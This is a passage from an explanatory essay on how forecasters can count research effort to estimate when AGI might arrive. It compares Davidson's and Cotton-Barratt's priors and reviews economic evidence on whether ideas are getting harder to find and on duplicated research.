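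The objection still has some force over shorter periods. Doubling every five years for fifty years multiplies cumulative research by about a thousand. If all that work fails, a forecaster should start to suspect that later researchers are achieving less than earlier ones did, but counting raw effort means assuming that they are not. Davidson points out that a forecaster can get more reasonable results by dividing their belief between raw effort and other counts. As failures accumulate, they can then shift weight away from the counts under which failure was least likely.

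### Diminishing returns within each year only

Davidson's intermediate definition counts each 1% increase in the number of researchers working in a given year as one trial, so the number of trials in a year depends only on the logarithm of that year's headcount. Going from 100 researchers to 1,000 therefore adds as many trials as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Under this definition, returns diminish as more people work at the same time, but earlier work does not make later work harder.

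If headcount grows exponentially, the number of trials per year rises linearly, and each year eventually contains about twice as many trials as the average earlier year. The annual chance of AGI slowly declines in the long run. Davidson considers this definition less principled than log effort because it does not fit the research model. In that model, ten times as many researchers multiply the year's output by 10^λ instead of adding a fixed number of trials. Deriving this count would require replacing L^λ with the logarithm of L and also keeping φ = 1, a value for which Davidson sees no support.

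Another problem with the logarithm is that the share of trials in each period depends on the unit of headcount. A lone researcher produces no trials, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. If headcount starts at one researcher and doubles every five years for sixty years, about 31% of the trials fall in the last decade. If it starts at 100, about 23% do. Counting the second workforce in teams of 100 would bring the share back to 31%, even though the research was the same.

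## The case for counting doublings of cumulative research

Counting by the logarithm of each year's headcount gives different results depending on whether the unit is one researcher or a team of 100. Counting percentage increases in all the research done so far avoids this problem, because a percentage increase is the same in any unit. Two arguments support this count. The first is that a forecaster who doesn't know even roughly how much research AGI requires has little reason to favour one doubling of effort over the next. The second, from economics, is that if progress gets harder as a technology improves, each further 1% improvement requires the same percentage increase in total research.

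### Not knowing the order of magnitude

Cotton-Barratt developed the argument from ignorance for problems that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling a mathematical conjecture or producing machine superintelligence. We can estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop fairly well, because the work repeats a known task, but we may not know the cost of developing fusion to within a factor of ten.

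He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D. Spending D units of resources solves it completely, and spending any less achieves nothing. The forecaster doesn't know D. As a test of serious ignorance, he suggests that no range from X to 10X should hold more than about 30% of the probability. Beliefs that pass this test cover several orders of magnitude. They should also vary smoothly, unless the forecaster has a particular solution in mind. On a logarithmic scale the probability curve is then wide and fairly flat, so Cotton-Barratt replaces it with a box that runs from the lowest plausible difficulty, x, to the highest, y. This is a log-uniform prior, which gives every doubling between x and y the same probability. The chance that z units of resources are enough is the fraction of the box below z:

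log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose x is 1,000 researcher-years and y is 20 doublings higher, at about 1.05 billion. Each doubling then has a 5% chance of containing the answer, and each tenfold range has about a 17% chance, well below the 30% limit. After ten doublings, the total is 1,024,000 researcher-years and the cumulative chance of success is 50%.

Seen from the start, the chance that one extra unit at z brings success is the slope of this formula, 1/(z(ln y − ln x)). But if z units have already failed, the forecaster knows that D is above z. They can cut off the box at that point and scale up what remains, which gives

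1 / (z(ln y − ln z))

In the example, after 1,024,000 failed researcher-years, the next one has a 1 in 7.1 million chance of success. Estimated at the start, the chance for that same researcher-year was 1 in 14.2 million. It has doubled because the failures have eliminated half of the box.

Someone who knows nothing about the scale of the problem can't choose x and y. For this case, Cotton-Barratt takes the Pareto distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen used for waiting times and applies it to resources. If z units have failed, the chance that a larger total Z also fails is (z/Z)^α. The chance that the next unit succeeds is the rate at which this expression falls when Z = z:

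α/z

Both formulas contain 1/z, so each additional researcher-year counts for less as the total grows. The Pareto version has α where the box has 1/(ln y − ln z). With α = 1, the next researcher-year in the example has about a 1 in 1 million chance of success. The next doubling has a 50% chance, compared with 10% for the box.

Cotton-Barratt sees no way to derive α from first principles and suggests estimating it from a very broad class of problems that people have solved. He thinks a forecaster may find the width of the box easier to judge. His 30% test does limit the choice of α, however. A Pareto distribution that starts at x with α = 1 puts 90% of its probability between x and 10x, which is too concentrated to represent ignorance about the order of magnitude. To pass the test, α must be below about 0.15, which gives the next doubling at most a 10% chance. As α approaches zero, the distribution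 becomes nearly log-uniform over any limited range.

A forecaster who is unsure how many researcher-years AGI will take may be just as unsure how many calendar years it will take, and could give equal probability to each doubling of elapsed time instead. For a field that is sixty years old and doubles its cumulative research every five years, the next sixty years contain one doubling of elapsed time but twelve doublings of cumulative research. Ignorance alone does not justify choosing researcher-years over other inputs, so the forecaster needs some reason to think that extra researchers speed up progress.

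### A 1% increase in total research

The economic argument assumes that extra researchers help. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. This definition follows from his growth model if φ is below 1 and each 1% improvement in technology has the same chance of producing AGI.

The two arguments are not fully independent, because the second of these assumptions rests partly on Davidson's uncertainty about how much the technology must improve. This is the same argument from ignorance, applied to technology instead of research. The growth model adds the link between technology and research.

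Davidson converts his annual chance of 1/300 into a chance per percentage increase in cumulative research by making the calendar count and the research count agree for a field that grows by 4.3% a year. At that rate, cumulative research doubles every 16.5 years, so the first doubling has about a 5% chance of success (Davidson gives roughly 6%).

He assumes that AI research grows 11% a year, so the total doubles every 6.6 years. That gives 9.6 failed doublings in the 64 years to the end of 2020 and 2.4 more doublings in the 16 years to 2036. With one virtual success, this produces his 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Using half a virtual success lowers the chance to 5.8%, and starting the count in 2000 raises it to 10%.

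Once the workforce stops growing, each doubling of cumulative research takes about twice as long as the one before. Davidson considers a case where the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. The chance that AGI has still not arrived after 10,000 years of effort is then 51% if we count doublings, but only 3% if we count calendar years. He regards this as convenient for people who think counting calendar years gives too little probability to AGI arriving in the distant future.

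### How failure changes the chance of the next doubling

Davidson's count and a log-uniform prior both start by treating all doublings of research alike, but a failed doubling lowers the estimated chance of success in the next one under Davidson's count and raises it under a log-uniform prior. Davidson gives every doubling the same unknown chance of success, so each failure suggests that this chance is low. A log-uniform prior assumes that the amount of research needed for AGI lies within a fixed range, so each failed doubling makes the remaining ones in that range more likely to contain it.

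If the first doubling of cumulative research has a 1 in 20 chance of producing AGI, then after n failed doublings the next has a chance of 1/(20 + n) in Davidson's formula with one virtual success. The chance is 1/(20 − n) if AGI is certain to arrive within 20 doublings and equally likely to arrive in each. It stays at 1/20 under a Pareto distribution over researcher-years.

| Failed doublings so far | Davidson's formula | Pareto distribution (α = 0.074) | Log-uniform prior over 20 doublings |
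|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 15 | 2.9% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 19 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Chance of success within 20 doublings, seen from the start | 51% | 64% | 100% |

The choice makes a large difference to forecasts. Someone who in 1956 gave equal probability to each of the next 20 doublings would, after 9.6 doublings without AGI, give the 2.4 doublings to 2036 a 23% chance, almost three times Davidson's figure. The result depends heavily on the upper bound, since spreading the probability over 40 doublings would give the same period only 8%.

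Davidson recommends a log-uniform prior for people who have good grounds for an upper bound, because his own formula handles bounds badly. In his example, a forecaster is sure that developing AGI takes more than 10²⁰ arithmetic operations on a computer and 90% confident that 10⁴⁰ are enough. His formula, with one virtual success, then puts more than half of the probability below 10²³, whereas a log-uniform prior that also puts 90% below 10⁴⁰ would not reach half until about 10³¹.

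Without grounds for an upper bound, a log-uniform prior gives an arbitrary chance per doubling, and the formula breaks down if research passes the bound without success. The upper bound Davidson considers for AGI is the total computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, which a colleague of his put at 10⁴¹ operations. Because this is a bound on computation, we can't infer from it how many researcher-years AGI might take. So a chance of success that falls with failure seems the better default for research effort.

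### Why a whole field may show logarithmic returns

For a single problem, equal chances per doubling describe only the forecaster's beliefs, because the problem stays unsolved until the total reaches D. But a field contains many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argues that its actual output should tend to rise with the logarithm of the resources invested. He calls this the "law of logarithmic returns".

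Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 10 units of effort each, ten that take about 100 and ten that take about 1,000. The first group takes 100 units in total, the second 1,000 and the third 10,000. If researchers start with the easiest, each tenfold increase in cumulative effort solves about ten more problems. The law assumes that difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, as they are here, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

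Researchers may not know which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt compares an ideal field with an ignorant one. The ideal field starts with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of resources, while the ignorant field divides its resources equally among all unsolved problems. In one of his examples, a field faces 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes 1 unit of resources to solve and each later problem takes 5% more than the one before, so the ideal field works from easiest to hardest.

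| Total resources spent | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all worked on at once |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53 | 21 |
| 500 | 66 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

When the field works from the easiest problem up, each doubling of resources solves 13 or 14 more problems, as the law predicts. The ignorant field solves 17 more, then 20, then 23, because it divides its resources among fewer unsolved problems as it goes on. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this acceleration is mostly an artefact of the fixed list, since real fields usually find new questions as they work. With 200 problems instead of 100, the acceleration nearly disappears over the same range of resources.

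The law fits AGI less well if AGI depends on one discovery that matters far more than any other in the field. Cotton-Barratt excludes such cases and suggests treating each as a single problem of unknown difficulty. The law is more useful if AGI will come from many separate advances, each of which makes it somewhat more likely.

### Drug approvals and other examples

Cotton-Barratt worked out the law before he came across Rescher's observation about first-rate discoveries, so the observation was a test of his theory. The theory passed, though he later collected examples that agreed with it.

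One piece of evidence for counting doublings is the roughly constant rate of American drug approvals. It counts against some alternatives. If the total number of approved drugs rose with the square root of cumulative resources, approvals per year would have grown half as fast as those resources. But a constant rate fits counting calendar years just as well as counting doublings of effort.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not fully explain the rising cost of each new drug. Stricter safety requirements, for example, would also raise it. He gives no figures for approvals or spending, so the example shows only a rough resemblance. Counting approvals also gives a minor variant of an existing drug the same weight as a major new treatment.

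He finds the same pattern in quality of life, which rises roughly logarithmically with consumption. People first buy the cheapest large improvements, such as clean drinking water, and only much later a mansion. This supports the general mechanism of taking the best opportunities first, but it is little evidence about research, where people often don't know which opportunities are best.

### Minimum costs and upper bounds

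Assuming equal chances per doubling works poorly for a project that includes a large, known amount of routine work. Cotton-Barratt imagines a project that combines a task of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine work. Suppose the unknown part is equally likely to fall in any doubling between 1 and 1,000,000 units. The chance that the whole project takes between 1,000 and 2,000 units is then 50%, because the unknown part is as likely to take less than 1,000 units as more. The next doubling has only an 8% chance and the one after that 6%. The forecaster can deal with this by subtracting the routine work and counting doublings of the remainder.

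A slow but certain method creates the opposite problem. If it takes 100,000 units of effort, a forecaster who is ignorant about faster methods should still expect success by 100,000 units at the latest, so some probability is concentrated at that point. This matters less for AGI than for many engineering projects, because nobody has a guaranteed way of building AGI in a known number of researcher-years.

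The problem may also be unsolvable with any finite amount of effort. Both the log-uniform prior and the Pareto distribution assume that a solution exists. When Davidson gives a 20% initial probability to AGI being impossible, his central figure for 2036 falls from 7.9% to 5.7%, and the failures up to 2020 raise the probability of impossibility to 28%.

### The scale used for output

Returns may be logarithmic on one measure of output but not on another. In the growth model with φ below 1, each doubling of research brings the same percentage improvement in technology, but not the same absolute gain. When Cotton-Barratt uses his law to explain experience curves, he similarly assumes that each breakthrough cuts costs by a percentage rather than a fixed amount.

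A forecaster who thinks AGI becomes more likely with each absolute gain in technology therefore should not use the economic argument to justify counting doublings. The argument from ignorance avoids this problem because it concerns only how much research AGI requires, so it needs no measure of output.

### The weight of the earliest research

Going from one researcher-year to 1,000 takes as many doublings as going from 1,000 to a million. If a field starts with a single researcher-year and eventually completes a million, half of its trials occur in the first 0.1% of the work. It is hard to believe that the few researchers who did that early work had as good a chance of building AGI as everyone who came after them.

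Allowing for research that the field inherited reduces the problem. If the inheritance was worth 1,000 researcher-years, the first 1,000 new researcher-years contain only 10% of the trials. Davidson's assumption of steady 11% growth implies an inheritance worth about ten years of work at the 1956 pace. His forecast is not very sensitive to this figure. Adding ten more failed doublings to the record would lower his probability for 2036 from 8% to about 6%.

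### Progress so far

Two fields that have done the same amount of research get the same forecast, even if one has solved most of the problems on the way to AGI and the other has solved none. When people can measure both the level and the rate of progress, as with the number of transistors on a chip, Davidson thinks they should extrapolate from those measurements instead.

Evidence about progress can also lower a forecast. Cotton-Barratt notes that another $100 spent today will almost certainly not solve fusion today, though his formulas always give the next unit some chance of success. Davidson suggests excluding any years in which AGI is clearly out of reach. Excluding 2021 to 2025 reduces his overall central estimate for 2036, an average of several counts, from 8.0% to 4.6%.

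### When the research takes place

Ten researchers working for a century and a thousand working for a year both add 1,000 researcher-years, so they add the same number of doublings to a given total. But the small group has a hundred years to learn from its results and build on them. Davidson says his preferred count "omits the benefits of spreading out research over serial time".

The omission comes from setting λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, the researchers who worked for a century would produce ten times as much as those who worked for a year. A lower λ accounts for duplicated work and crowding, but not for an experiment that takes ten years to run.

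## Whether research gets harder as it proceeds

Counting every researcher-year equally requires φ = 1, while counting doublings of cumulative research requires φ below 1. Economists have argued since the 1990s about which of these describes research in general, mostly using data on economic growth. More recently, a few researchers have tried to answer the question for software.

### Jones's argument against φ = 1

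With φ = 1 and λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers should permanently double the growth rate of technology. When Jones wrote in 1995, the number of scientists and engineers in American research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, so technology growth of 1% a year should have risen to more than 5%, but growth had not sped up at all. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, made the same comparison with the share of American workers in research, which tripled between 1950 and 1993 while income per person stayed on its long-run path.

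These figures rule out φ = 1 with λ = 1 for the economy as a whole, but not for a single technology. Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, pointed out that a growing economy develops more kinds of product, and that improving all of them takes more research. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 10 products and, decades later, 5,000 work on 50. Each product has had 100 researchers throughout and may have improved at a constant rate. Research productivity would appear to have fallen fivefold, even though it had not changed for any product. If Young's explanation fully accounted for the figures, a forecaster could still count researcher-years equally within one field such as AI. To test it, economists needed to compare research and progress within individual products.

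### Turning spending into researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made that comparison for computer chips, crops, medicines and individual firms. Companies and governments usually report how much they spend on research, not how many people do it. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers.

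For instance, if a firm's research budget grows tenfold while graduate pay grows fivefold, its effective number of researchers only doubles. Without this correction, rising salaries would look like rising effort, and research productivity would seem to fall in any growing economy, even one with φ = 1. The method also gives less weight to researchers who earn less, which accounts for differences in ability only if pay reflects them.

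Bloom and colleagues measured progress across the whole American economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, and research productivity fell 41-fold. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that fall, and the rise in research effort accounts for the rest. At this rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

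Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but their research effort rose 18-fold. If φ and λ were both 1, that increase would have cut the doubling time to about six weeks by 2014. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure when they published the paper in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

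The size of the increase depends on which spending counts as chip research. Counting each firm's research budget in proportion to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors gives an 8-fold rise, and a broader definition gives 26-fold. Intel alone gives 347-fold, mainly because it was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. The blog Nintil takes the Intel figure as a hint that some companies may have become worse at research, which would not mean that ideas had become scarcer.

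The table gives the results for the other cases. Where there are two figures, they come from narrower and broader measures of research effort.

| Area | Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, 1969–2009 | percentage growth in yield | 5- to 23-fold | 12- to 52-fold |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | percentage growth in yield | 7- to 23-fold | 6- to 19-fold |
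| Wheat, 1969–2009 | percentage growth in yield | 2- to 6-fold | 4- to 12-fold |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | percentage growth in yield | 1.7- to 11-fold | from a 1.7-fold rise to a 4-fold fall |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | number of approvals | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | years of life saved | 5- to 24-fold | 5- to 25-fold |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | years of life saved | 3.5- to 14-fold | 1.2- to 5-fold |
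| 469 firms, over three decades | percentage growth in sales | 4-fold | 9-fold |

Cotton is the one clear exception, and only when research on pests and weeds is included. The firms also varied a great deal. Research productivity rose at about 12% of those in the table and stayed roughly constant at fewer than 5%.

Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell steeply. In 1985 each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. That possibility matters for AI because it is a much younger field than farming or medicine.

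### From 18 times the researchers to a value of φ

With λ = 1, research productivity in the research model is

(Ȧ/A) / L = δA^(φ − 1)

For computer chips, A is the number of transistors on a chip, and φ follows in three steps:

- At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled 21.5 times in the 43 years from 1971 to 2014.
- Research productivity fell 18-fold, which is about 4.2 halvings, since 2^4.2 is roughly 18.
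- Research productivity therefore halved 4.2/21.5, or 0.19, times for each doubling of A. This makes 1 − φ equal to 0.19, and φ about 0.8.

Bloom and colleagues reach the same figure, 0.2, by dividing the rate at which research productivity fell (about 7% a year) by the rate at which the number of transistors grew (35% a year). Each doubling of the number of transistors raised the number of researchers needed for the next doubling by about 14%.

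Their other estimates imply much lower values. φ is about −2.4 for the whole economy, between −1.5 and −6.2 for crops other than cotton, and between −0.8 and 0.1 in the firm-level figures. φ is highest for chips, even though research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole, because chips improved so much. The decline for chips was spread over 21 doublings, whereas total factor productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year.

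The figure of 0.8 for φ can't simply be applied to AI, because it depends on how progress is measured. If a chip's usefulness rises with the square root of its transistor count, measuring progress by usefulness gives a φ of 0.6 for the same research.

For chips, a φ of 0.8 was too far below 1 for researcher-years to count almost equally. If research effort grew smoothly between 1971 and 2014, counting researcher-years equally would place 52% of the progress in the last ten years, but those years contained 23% of the doublings because the pace of doubling never changed.

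### Percentage gains or absolute gains

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that these results depend on treating an idea as a percentage improvement. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chipmakers were adding transistors over a million times faster with 18 times as many researchers.

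The two calculations are compatible. When φ is 0.8, each researcher adds many more transistors than before but a smaller percentage of the total. The objection therefore bears on Davidson's separate assumption that equal percentage gains bring equal chances of AGI, not on the estimate of φ. A forecaster who assumes instead that equal absolute gains bring equal chances can count researcher-years equally only if φ is 0. Some of the firm-level estimates are close to 0, but those for chips, crops and the whole economy are not.

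Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of measuring progress inconsistently. Bloom and colleagues measured crops by percentage growth, although yields rose by a roughly constant number of bushels a year. In medicine they counted years of life saved, on the grounds that life expectancy had historically risen in a straight line. If a measure is chosen because past progress looks steady on it, any increase in the number of researchers will appear as a fall in productivity. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, medical research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

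This is a serious problem for the medical results but much less of one for the crop results. As Bloom and colleagues replied, if even straight-line growth takes exponentially more research, exponential growth must be getting harder. Corn, soybean and wheat researchers each added less than their predecessors, both in bushels and as a percentage, so research productivity fell on both measures.

### How far the measurements could be wrong

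Guzey and colleagues try to show that even the 18-fold rise for chips could disappear. They start from the 8-fold estimate and halve it because semiconductor research now serves many other products, such as solar cells. They then suppose that the best engineers moved into software, leaving chip researchers a quarter as productive, which removes the rest of the increase. Finally, they assume that ageing, bureaucratic firms make research twice as hard. Under these assumptions, the number of equivalent researchers needed has fallen by half since 1971.

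They call this a hypothetical exercise and say they find it implausible that the number stayed constant. The last two steps are guesses, and without them effort still rose fourfold, which puts φ at about 0.9. Bloom and colleagues asked in reply whether anyone really believes that the same number of constant-quality researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. An error would have to be very large to bring φ to 1, although a smaller one could bring it close.

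The evidence for the whole economy is easier to challenge. Total factor productivity in the United States fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16%. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Guzey and colleagues conclude that the statistic is useless as a measure of innovation, partly because it misses most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia. They are right that it is a poor guide to any one decade or country. But research productivity would have been constant only if the statistic understated innovation 41 times more severely in the 2000s than in the 1930s.

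The objection from Guzey and colleagues that matters most for AI is that each case study follows a single technology. An economist two hundred years ago might have studied mechanical gears and seen improvements getting harder, with no way of knowing that transistors would replace them. AI researchers can also switch from one approach to another, and the first improvements to a new approach may be easy. Data on the whole economy should in principle capture such switches, but only through the statistic that they distrust.

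Even so, they agree that Jones was right about growth models. They quote a 2018 interview in which Romer, whose own model set φ at 1, said that Jones was right and that explaining long-run growth requires some kind of diminishing returns or constraint.

### Whether invention or growth has become harder

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, looked separately at how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They tracked patenting by all American firms for 45 years. The average number of patents per unit of research input rose, and they found no systematic decline in patenting after allowing for research inputs. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The decline was in the growth that patents do not account for.

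An article in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. The distinction also affects expectations about AI. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains that a large supply of AI researchers would be the obvious remedy if low output per researcher were holding the economy back, but perhaps not if the obstacle lay elsewhere.

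For a forecaster counting attempts at AGI, invention matters more than economic growth. The work by Fort and colleagues therefore weakens the evidence from firms' sales and from the whole economy, where poor growth may have causes other than research. It does not affect the evidence on transistors and crop yields, which measures the technology directly. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because changes in the law affect how many patents firms file. Research productivity can also fall while the flow of patents stays steady, if each new patent brings a smaller percentage improvement.

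### The burden of knowledge

The usual explanation for φ below 1 is that researchers find the easy ideas first. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones proposed another explanation, that as knowledge accumulates, researchers have to learn more before they can add to it, even if the remaining ideas are no harder than the old ones. According to Bloom and colleagues, he found that the age at which inventors first patented had risen and that research teams had grown.

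Longer training and larger teams affect the count differently. If researchers who retire at 65 start at 30 instead of 25, each career loses an eighth of its researcher-years, but each remaining year may be as productive as before. If an invention that once took two specialists now takes four, output per researcher-year halves. Only larger teams reduce research productivity as economists measure it.

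The two mechanisms also differ in whether they can be reversed. Better textbooks, or a new approach that makes old knowledge unnecessary, can lighten the burden of knowledge, so a field's age may be a poor guide to how much its researchers need to learn. But nothing can restore an easy discovery that somebody has already made. Both mechanisms lower φ, so a measured value of φ does not show which one is at work.

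The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* presents growth as a balance between ideas getting harder to find and people getting better at finding them. It adds that growth has sped up over the long run, so the improvement has generally outpaced the rising difficulty. Part of that improvement came from having more people, which is counted in L in the research model, and part came from better tools, which φ already includes.

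### Estimates for software

A natural measure of progress in software is how much less computation a new program needs to match an old one. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies the research model to American productivity, computer chess and other areas of software. Its chess example is Stockfish, an open-source program whose efficiency improved fairly steadily from 2013 to 2024, apart from a jump in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks.

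The simplest way to estimate returns is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. In the research model, this ratio equals λ/(1 − φ) under steady growth, so it does not determine φ unless λ is known. Suppose efficiency grows by 40% a year and research effort by 20%, giving a ratio of 2. Then φ is 0.5 if λ = 1, 0.75 if λ = 0.5, and 0.9 if λ = 0.2. Bloom and colleagues could state a value for each field only because they assumed λ = 1.

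Even the ratio is hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that research effort on a chess program could mean the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow group often grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing. If the narrow group grew by 40% a year in the example and the broad group by 10%, the ratio would be 1 for the narrow group and 4 for the broad one, and φ at λ = 1 would be 0 or 0.75 respectively. Researchers also use more and more computing power for experiments, so an estimate based on headcount alone will credit them with progress that came from the extra computing power.

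Software efficiency is not a single number either. An innovation may save a large program far more computation than a small one, and the computation needed to pass a narrow test may fall while the amount needed for a broad one barely changes. Erdil and colleagues add that how a statistician models random fluctuations in progress can change the estimates substantially.

Their most telling result is that often no measure of research effort fits the record significantly better than a model with λ = 0, in which the number of researchers makes no difference. This is weak evidence that software researchers contribute nothing, because when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly over a few years, a model based on effort and one based on calendar time produce nearly the same curve. But it does mean that such records provide little direct support for any particular φ in AI. Erdil and colleagues cite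 a 2018 review by Neves and Sequeira that combined estimates from many studies of research and found only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows.

The fields with good measurements may also be unrepresentative. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not construct a series for all the relevant research, which covered generators, fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and much else. AI progress similarly depends on chips, data and mathematics as well as the work of AI researchers.

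### Two counts that fit steady growth

Computer chips have the best data, and several combinations of φ and λ fit that data equally well. The table shows how many times transistor counts would have doubled between 1971 and 2014 under each combination, both if research effort grew smoothly by its actual factor of 18 and if it stayed at its 1971 level. Every row starts from the 1971 pace of doubling.

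| λ | φ | Doublings with effort rising 18-fold | Doublings with effort frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 126 | 21.5 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 21.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 21.5 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 21.5 | 19 |
| 0 | 1 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Raw effort, in the top row, predicts nearly six times as many doublings as chipmakers achieved. A forecaster who uses it would need some special reason to think that AI research escapes the diminishing returns found for chips and most crops. Log effort, in the second row, and the calendar count, in the bottom row, both match the record exactly. They differ only in the last column, which the record can't test because the chip industry never froze its research effort.

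## How much more is found when more people search at once

The chip record fits a λ of 1, 0.5 or 0.1 equally well if φ changes to match. To choose between these values, we need other evidence on what happens when more people do research at the same time. Economists expect λ to be below 1 because researchers repeat one another's work, race for the same discoveries, and find it hard to coordinate in large groups.

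### Duplicated work

If each researcher picks one of the 10,000 approaches to AGI on the list at random and keeps the result private until the end of the year, a thousand researchers will test about 950 different approaches, because few of them make the same choice. Ten thousand researchers will test about 6,300, and a hundred thousand will test almost the whole list. The first tenfold increase in headcount multiplies the number of approaches tested by 6.6 (a λ of 0.82), but the second multiplies it by only 1.6 (a λ of 0.20). So λ need not be constant, and may fall as a field becomes crowded relative to the number of promising things to try.

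If one researcher in this example drops out, the field loses only the results that nobody else obtained. For small changes in headcount, λ therefore equals the share of results that only one person obtained. With 10,000 researchers that share is 58%, so 1% more researchers produce about 0.58% more results.

Records of simultaneous discovery are therefore relevant. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, such as Newton's and Leibniz's calculus. Robert Merton's *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) describes 264 cases, 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three. If scientists searched as blindly as the researchers in the example, that ratio of triple to double discoveries would imply a λ of about 0.6.

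This figure is unreliable because neither list counts the discoveries that only one person made, so we have to infer their number from an assumption about how people search. If Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases came from a pool of 200 discoveries, λ would be 0.26, but if they came from a pool of 2,000, it would be 0.93. The lists may also miss a lot of duplication. Merton argued that many discoveries have only one name attached because other people working on them heard the news and stopped. But some multiple discoveries were not simultaneous. Botanists rediscovered Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900, more than thirty years after he published them, which shows poor communication rather than too many people working at once.

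Ogburn and Thomas thought that an invention becomes almost inevitable once a society has the knowledge it requires. If so, several people make the same discovery at about the same time because they were all waiting for the same earlier result, and extra researchers would not have brought the discovery forward by much. Better communication would raise λ if the problem is duplication, but would do less if everyone has to wait for the same result.

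### Races for the same discovery

The first scientist to make a discovery gets most of the credit, and the first firm to make one gets the patent. This encourages scientists and firms to crowd into the same promising problems, but the extra effort is not always wasted.

Suppose a team takes ten years on average to make a discovery, and its chance of success is the same at every moment. If ten such teams work independently, the first success comes after one year on average, so λ is 1. Counting every researcher-year equally relies on this kind of independence. Now suppose instead that every team follows the same plan, which takes between nine and eleven years. With ten teams, the first success comes after about 9.2 years on average instead of ten. Ten times as many teams make the discovery about 9% faster, so λ is about 0.04.

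The value of a race depends on how much the competitors' approaches differ and how much luck is involved. Ten AI companies training similar systems would gain much less from their numbers than ten with different ideas about how to build AGI.

### Brooks's law

The need to coordinate can slow people down even when nobody duplicates work. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. Ten people form 45 such pairs, and fifty form 1,225.

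If each person spends 1% of their working time on each colleague, the group does the work of

n × (1 − 0.01(n − 1))

undisturbed people. Ten people do the work of 9.1, fifty do the work of 25.5, and a hundred do the work of one. Organisations avoid this outcome by dividing people into teams. A hundred people in ten teams of ten, with only the team leaders talking across teams, have 495 channels instead of 4,950.

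Brooks's other reason is that newcomers need training, which takes up the time of people who already know the project. Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left and five newcomers join them. While in training, each newcomer produces nothing and takes up half of one programmer's time. The project finishes about five days early if training lasts one month, and about ten days late if it lasts two. The same newcomers would be worth having if the project had two years to run, so training matters more in a sudden surge than in decades of steady growth.

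Later tests of Brooks's law have had mixed results. In simulations that Tarek Abdel-Hamid published in 1989, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always delay it. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2016) studied 58 open-source software projects with more than 30,000 developers in total and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. But *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that doubling the number of contributors to open-source projects was associated with about 2.5 times the output, which would put λ at 1.3. Part of that association may arise because active projects attract more volunteers.

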